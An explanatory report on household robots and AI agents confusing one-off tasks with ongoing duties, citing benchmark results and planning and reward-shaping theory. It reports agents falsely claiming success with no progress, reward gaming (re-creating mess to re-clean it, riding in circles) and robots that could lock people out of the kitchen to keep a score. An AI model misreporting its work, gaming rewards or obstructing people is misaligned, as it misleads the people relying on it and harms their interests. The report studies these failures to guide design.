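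The test also suggests why a designer might be tempted to end a duty early. When Maldaner and colleagues lengthened the tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 agents that slept between checks cost about ten times as much as agents that waited for the page to change ($4.65 against $0.48) and completed fewer tasks (56% against 69%).

Agents that act in a simulated home often stop before they have succeeded even once. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 short household episodes. The agent saw only its own camera images and got no signal that an action had worked. It had to end each episode with a report, such as "success" or "open", which a program checked against the actual state of the house. The table covers five of the models.

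| Model | Goal state true at the end | Also correctly reported | Commonest wrong ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | False report, 24.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | False report, 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | No report, 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | False report, 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | False report, 69.9% |

In the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of the false success reports came when the agent had made no progress. The agents may have misjudged the scene, or they may have used the report as a default way to end the task.

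Better movement did not eliminate false reports of completion. When Chen and colleagues added a signal for a blocked path or an object out of reach, GPT-5.4's false reports fell by only 3.6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 23 points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and its rate of correct endings rose by less than one point.

Newer models still sometimes make this mistake. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Gemini 4 and a DeepSeek model each had to sit on a couch. Both treated issuing the sit command as having sat down, so they reported that they were seated and stopped, and both failed the check.

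Many robot policies have no way to report that a task is finished. *ReViP* (2026) treats such a policy as having declared completion when its actions stop changing much, and calls this a false completion if the goal is unmet. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) gives a household example, in which one policy never succeeded. It rarely got stuck, but typically completed its motions and left the toilet dirty. The best policy removed the whole dirty spot in 60% of its 20 runs.

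False reports are avoidable, though. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) examined two versions of a trained agent on LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The agent failed some tasks, but neither version ended an episode by claiming a success that the official check rejected.

Wrongly judging a duty "done" is worse if the robot also drops the duty, because it then never checks again. This does not happen under the release view, where finishing a clean-up does not end the duty. On the planning view, whatever creates the jobs must keep running after each job ends. In reinforcement learning, the designer must make sure that training does not treat the first clear counter as the point after which no more reward is possible.

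A separate success detector can also help. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compared three rules for deciding when a robot's movement policy should hand control back to the model that plans its steps. Using a success detector worked consistently well, even with moderate errors, and letting the planning model decide worked worst. In an ongoing duty, such a detector can end a single clean-up but should not be able to end the duty itself.

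### A state that holds only for a moment

Suppose a robot pushes a freezer door shut, correctly confirms that it is closed, and leaves. The seal doesn't grip, and the door swings open ten seconds later.

A robot may also pass through the required state on its way to somewhere else. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) describes a task in which a robot pushes a cube to a target, and notes that the robot is much more likely to move the cube through the target by accident than to stop it there. The paper therefore counts a run as successful only if the cube is at the target when the run ends.

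Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)*, measured how large the difference can be between reaching a goal and still meeting it at the end. They tested 13 configurations of vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They changed the instruction while the simulated robot was working, then gave it 300 more steps. One score recorded whether the new goal held for ten observations in a row, and another recorded whether it held at the end of the run.

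In one group of tests, the new instruction changed the required final state, for example that of a drawer. Each policy had 450 trials.

| Policy | Held for ten observations | Held at the end |
|---|---|---|
| DM0.5 | 64.9% (292 trials) | 0.22% (1 trial) |
| π0.5 | 62.9% (283 trials) | 0.67% (3 trials) |

Most of these robots probably met the goal in passing, rather than reaching it and then losing it by bad luck. Jiang and colleagues saved 94 situations and continued each one twice, once with the new instruction and once with the old. In 37 of them, all cases where the new instruction asked for a different final state, the new goal held for ten observations in both continuations. With the old instruction, the robot had met a goal that nobody had given it, perhaps because a drawer stands open for a while before the robot closes it. At the end of the run, the new goal held in five of the 94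 continuations with the new instruction and in none with the old one.

Stopping a test at the first success hides these errors. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), the goal was supposed to hold for 300 steps, but another part of the program stopped each run at the first step that met it. Each of the 173 successes by systems with a high-level agent was therefore based on a single step. In one run without verification, the program recorded a success while a block was still falling at about 1.66 metres per second, or 8 centimetres per control step.

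A longer holding test would have caught the falling block. At 20 steps a second, 300 steps last 15 seconds. That is long enough for most things the robot has placed badly to fall, roll or swing open, but far too short to detect someone opening the freezer an hour later.

The easiest remedy is often to choose a goal state that lasts without further action. "The latch has clicked" is a better goal than "the door is closed", and "the cup is ten centimetres from the edge" is better than "the cup is on the shelf". A planner can use the stricter condition as an ordinary final-state goal. Under the release view, monitoring catches the remaining errors. Rewarding the robot for every second the door is closed gives it an incentive to push until the seal grips.

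### When a later job undoes an earlier one

Suppose three tins stand on the counter, with the tea on top of the flour and the rice on its own. Someone wants the flour on the rice and the rice on the tea. A robot that treats these as two separate jobs has to undo the first to do the second, whichever it starts with.

If the robot starts with the rice, it can put the rice on the tea, but then the flour is at the bottom of the stack and the robot has to take the stack apart to reach it. If it starts with the flour, it moves the tea aside and puts the flour on the rice, but then has to lift the flour off to move the rice. Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who studied a version with blocks in the 1970s. The shortest plan mixes the two jobs by moving the tea to the counter, then the rice onto the tea, then the flour onto the rice.

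Some planners work out the order of steps by recording why each step is in the plan. They store each reason as a causal link, which consists of a step that makes a condition true, the condition, and a later step that needs it. Another step threatens the link if it would make the condition false and could fall between those two steps. The planner then moves the threatening step before the first step or after the second.

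The robot can move the rice only when nothing is on top of it. Nothing is on it at the start, so the planner has the robot move the rice before putting the flour on it. The robot also needs nothing on top of the tea when it lifts the tea off the flour, so it has to move the tea before putting the rice on it. This leaves only the correct order, which is to move the tea, then the rice, then the flour.

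Planners of this kind treat the goal as a condition required by an imaginary last step. A causal link therefore protects "the rice is on the tea" only until the end of the plan. If the household wants the tins to stay in that order, the link has to last through every later plan until the robot is released from that duty. Even then, the link restricts only the robot's own steps, so a child can still knock the stack over.

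Recent agents lose earlier results similarly, though often through clumsiness rather than bad ordering. In *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot that had to put a bowl containing an onion into a microwave. The robot lost its grip, and the onion ended up on the turntable while the bowl fell to the floor. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning*, a robot's grasp pushed an open drawer shut, and none of the robot's drawer-opening policies could handle the resulting arm position.

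*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model on 12 benchmarks and lists the loss of earlier progress among the model's recurring failures. In one run, a jar the robot was holding beside the counter tilted during the next movement and fell. In a prototype test based on household needs, the agent concentrated on its current step and left a refrigerator open. The paper recommends rechecking earlier conditions instead of assuming that a completed subgoal stays completed.

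Longer sequences give some idea of the effect of these errors. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* had five models each attempt ten sequences of goals from the CALVIN benchmark. All five reached the first goal in seven or eight sequences. GPT-6 Astra reached the third goal in seven, Gemini 3.8 and Claude Opus 5.5 in four, GPT-5.6 Sol in one and Claude Fable in none. Ten sequences per model is a small sample, and some of the drop comes from models failing at a new goal rather than undoing earlier work.

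A robot's progress records can hide the loss of a condition it had already achieved. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tracks household tasks as a series of stages and never rechecks a completed stage. That is reasonable there, because the stages are used to find where a run failed, and a separate check decides success. A robot that kept its own records this way would still record the refrigerator as shut after the door had come open.

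The planning view has the strongest remedy for this error, since a planner can detect the conflict before the robot moves. Under the release view, the damage is detected only after it happens, unless the duty also has a preventive goal. Rewarding the robot for each minute in the right state discourages the damage but gives the robot no method for avoiding it.

### Paying for the clean-up instead of the clear counter

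A designer who treats an ongoing duty as a series of separate jobs may reward the robot for each job. Suppose three items are on the counter, the robot takes one minute to remove an item or put one back, and the test lasts an hour. The robot gets 1 point for each item it removes.

A robot that clears the counter and stops earns 3 points. Another robot clears the counter in three minutes, then spends the remaining 57 minutes of the hour putting one item back and removing it again. It completes 28 two-minute rounds, each worth one point, and puts the item back once more in the last minute. It earns 3 + 28 = 31 points.

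If the designer instead gives 1 point for each minute that ends with a clear counter, the first robot earns 58 points, one for each minute from 3 to 60. The second earns 29, one at minute 3 and one at the end of each round.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a vacuum cleaner to make the same point in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. If the score is the amount of dirt the machine cleans up in an eight-hour shift, the machine scores highest by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. They suggest awarding points for each clean square at each moment, perhaps with a deduction for electricity and noise. In general, they advise scoring the result people want in the environment rather than the behaviour the designer expects to produce it.

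A robot rewarded for clear minutes earns nothing until the third item is gone. If it learns by trial and error, it could take a long time to discover that removing the first two was useful. Designers therefore like to add smaller rewards along the way, and these can bring the original problem back.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) which extra rewards can be added to a task without changing the optimal policy. They describe a simulated bicycle rider that earned a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, and so learned to ride in small circles.

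Their solution is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. If Φ is minus the number of items on the counter and γ = 1 for the single hour, removing an item earns +1 and putting one back earns −1, so each round of replacing and removing adds up to zero.

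| What earns points | Clears and stops | Keeps replacing and removing |
|---|---|---|
| Each item removed | 3 | 31 |
| Each minute that ends clear | 58 | 29 |
| Shaping reward alone | 3 | 2 |
| Clear minutes plus shaping | 61 | 31 |

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so the discounted shaping rewards over T steps add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). Over an endless run with bounded potentials and γ below 1, the first term goes to zero, and every policy receives the same total shaping reward from a given start state. Ng and colleagues prove that this kind of extra reward never changes which policies are best, and that no other form guarantees this in every environment.

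The formula also accounts for messes that other people make. When the family puts down two cups, the potential falls by 2, and the robot recovers those points by clearing the cups away. A robot that earned points only for removals would score more if the family made more mess.

Shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even when that policy is bad. If a robot can earn more clear minutes by keeping people away, keeping them away will still be its best policy after shaping.

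Under the other two views, a robot is less likely to make a mess in order to clean it up. On the release view, it adopts a clean-up goal only when the counter is cluttered, and it gains nothing by creating the clutter. A planner also gains nothing by putting a cup back on the counter, unless someone scores it on the number of jobs it completes.

### A one-off job that is never certain enough

A robot can also mistake an achievement goal for a maintenance goal. Told to "clear the counter", it should finish and leave, but it might instead keep checking the counter indefinitely.

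The best-known illustration is the task of filling a cauldron, from a talk that Soares gave at Google and published as a transcript, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). In his slides, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, a broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. A broom that maximises its expected score prefers a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron to a 99.9% chance. Since nothing else affects its score, it has a reason to put any amount of effort into that small improvement.

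Limiting the score does not solve this. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* considers a broom whose score depends only on events before a certain time and reaches its maximum of 1 once the cauldron is 90% full. The broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is at least 90% full, so it can always try to raise the probability that it is.

A designer might tell the broom to stop once it is 95% sure the task is done. That works if the broom stops for good on reaching 95%. If it instead interprets the rule as "stay at least 95% sure", it has a new maintenance goal about its own beliefs. Its confidence should fall as time passes since its last check, so it has to go back and check again.

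Suppose the kitchen robot starts out 50% sure that the counter is clear, and each look is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. One clear reading makes it 90% sure, two make it 98.8% sure and three make it 99.86% sure. If it wrongly declares the task done, the family has ten minutes of clutter, and each look is as bad for them as six seconds of clutter, or 0.1 minutes. After two clear readings, the expected loss from stopping is 0.12 minutes, so another look might be worthwhile. After three, it is about 0.014 minutes. Even a perfect fourth look could not save more than that, so the robot should stop. Only a robot with a duty to keep the counter clear has a reason to look again later, because the counter may have changed.

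Chen and colleagues found many agents that carried on after reaching the goal, although probably not because they mistook one kind of goal for the other. InternVL3.5-38B ended 399 of its 1,000 episodes with the goal state true, but in 201 of those it ran out of steps without reporting that it had finished. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were movements around the house. Agents that stopped correctly did so within an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps of reaching the goal.

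Extra work can also undo the result. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the model put away a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on a stand, then went back to adjust one earcup. The adjustment pulled the headphones off the stand, and the model did not hang them up again before its steps ran out.

The broom's problem applies most directly to a robot that maximises an explicit score. A robot that runs on a language model may understand "fill the cauldron" as a person would. For a score-maximising robot, Soares suggests making the goal a "task", which is limited in space, in time, in how fully the agent can satisfy it and in how much effort it requires. Deducting from the score each time the robot looks sets the limit on effort. The other two views largely avoid the problem, because an agent may drop an achievement goal based on a belief it is not certain of, and a planner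 keeps checking only if somebody asks it for another plan.

### Clearing up for someone who has moved on

People often ask for a state so that they can use it in a way that ends it. Somebody says "clear the counter" at 08:00 because she is going to bake, and at 10:00 she lays out flour, eggs and butter. A robot that has mistaken her request for a maintenance goal removes them, and records each removal as a successful repair. Similarly, a robot that treated "run me a bath" as a maintenance goal would refill the tub whenever the bather drained it.

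In a related error, the robot continues with its original task after someone has given it a new one. The policies Jiang and colleagues tested succeeded at the original object-handling tasks 95.8% of the time on average. When the instruction changed midway to a different object, the average success rate fell to 1.6%.

Those that eventually handled the new object usually finished the old job first. In one test, the instruction changed from placing a tin of soup to placing cream cheese. DM0.5 placed the cheese within 300 steps in 4 of 15 runs and within 600 steps in all 15, but it placed the soup first every time. It completed the original job first in 184 of its 192 successful changes of object.

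These robots were not maintaining a state, so the tests are only indirect evidence about duties that continue too long, but they do suggest that a robot's behaviour can outlast the instruction behind it. Jiang and colleagues also found that the arm's position sometimes mattered more than the instruction. When they restarted DM0.5 and π0.5 with the arm where it had been when the instruction changed, each policy first touched the nearer of two objects in all 40 tests, though that was the correct object in only 20. From a neutral position, DM0.5 touched the correct object first in all 40 tests and π0.5 did so in 29.

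Ending the goal in software may not be enough when the robot is already holding an object. In tests where the robot had to switch to a new object after gripping the old one, a simple script that opened the gripper and moved the arm back raised success with the new object from 2% to 38% for π0.5 and from 8% to 48% for DM0.5. But the old object fell in 49 of 50 trials for each policy, so a robot that released a glass this way could break it.

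Standing rules can cause the same confusion. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a simulated test of whether robots remember and revise instructions, includes rules that set a default storage place for a certain object. Such a rule specifies where the object goes when the robot has to put it away. A robot that treated the rule as a duty to keep the object there would return it to storage every time someone left it out to use.

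On the release view, the robot should drop a goal when the reason for it lapses, so it helps to record the reason with the request, as in "clear the counter so that I can bake". On the planning view, a robot under Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint has to put back only what it moved, so it would leave the baker's eggs on the counter. A reward for each minute the counter stays clear makes unwanted clearing worse unless the designer ends the reward when the job is done.

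A rule that the robot should leave alone anything the person who gave the instruction has changed herself is right for the baker. It would be wrong for someone who wants a counter kept clear, because she also puts cups on the counter and the robot would leave them there.

### Holding the state at any cost

A robot that takes "clear the counter" to mean "keep the counter clear" also has a reason to keep people off the counter, which the actual request does not give it.

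On the counter day, the first robot scored 759 clear minutes. A robot that cleared the counter by 08:06 and then locked the kitchen would score 834, a gain of 75 minutes, but nobody could cook for an hour. Even if the score excluded the cooking hour, that robot would still gain 15 minutes, from lunch and from the pans. A robot that threw away all the cups would also score well.

Soares contrasts the broom's score with a human's score for the same job. The human's score also gives 1 for a full cauldron, but it subtracts 10 if the workshop floods and 1,000,000 if someone gets killed, and it includes many other terms. In the kitchen, locking the door earns 75 points, so a penalty of more than 1.25 points for each of the 60 minutes the cook can't get in would outweigh that gain. The designer has to think of that penalty in advance, and of another for the missing cups.

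No test of household robots seems to have measured how often they obstruct people to keep something in a particular state. Tests with one-off goals would rarely reveal this, because the run ends before obstructing anyone would help the robot, and many have no people in the scene.

A hard constraint that the doorway must always be free protects the family even when blocking it would raise the robot's score. The designer can instead include the family's access in the condition the robot maintains, but the robot then has to judge when people want to use the counter. These safeguards matter just as much when the robot correctly treats "keep the counter clear" as an ongoing task, because it has the same reason to lock the kitchen.
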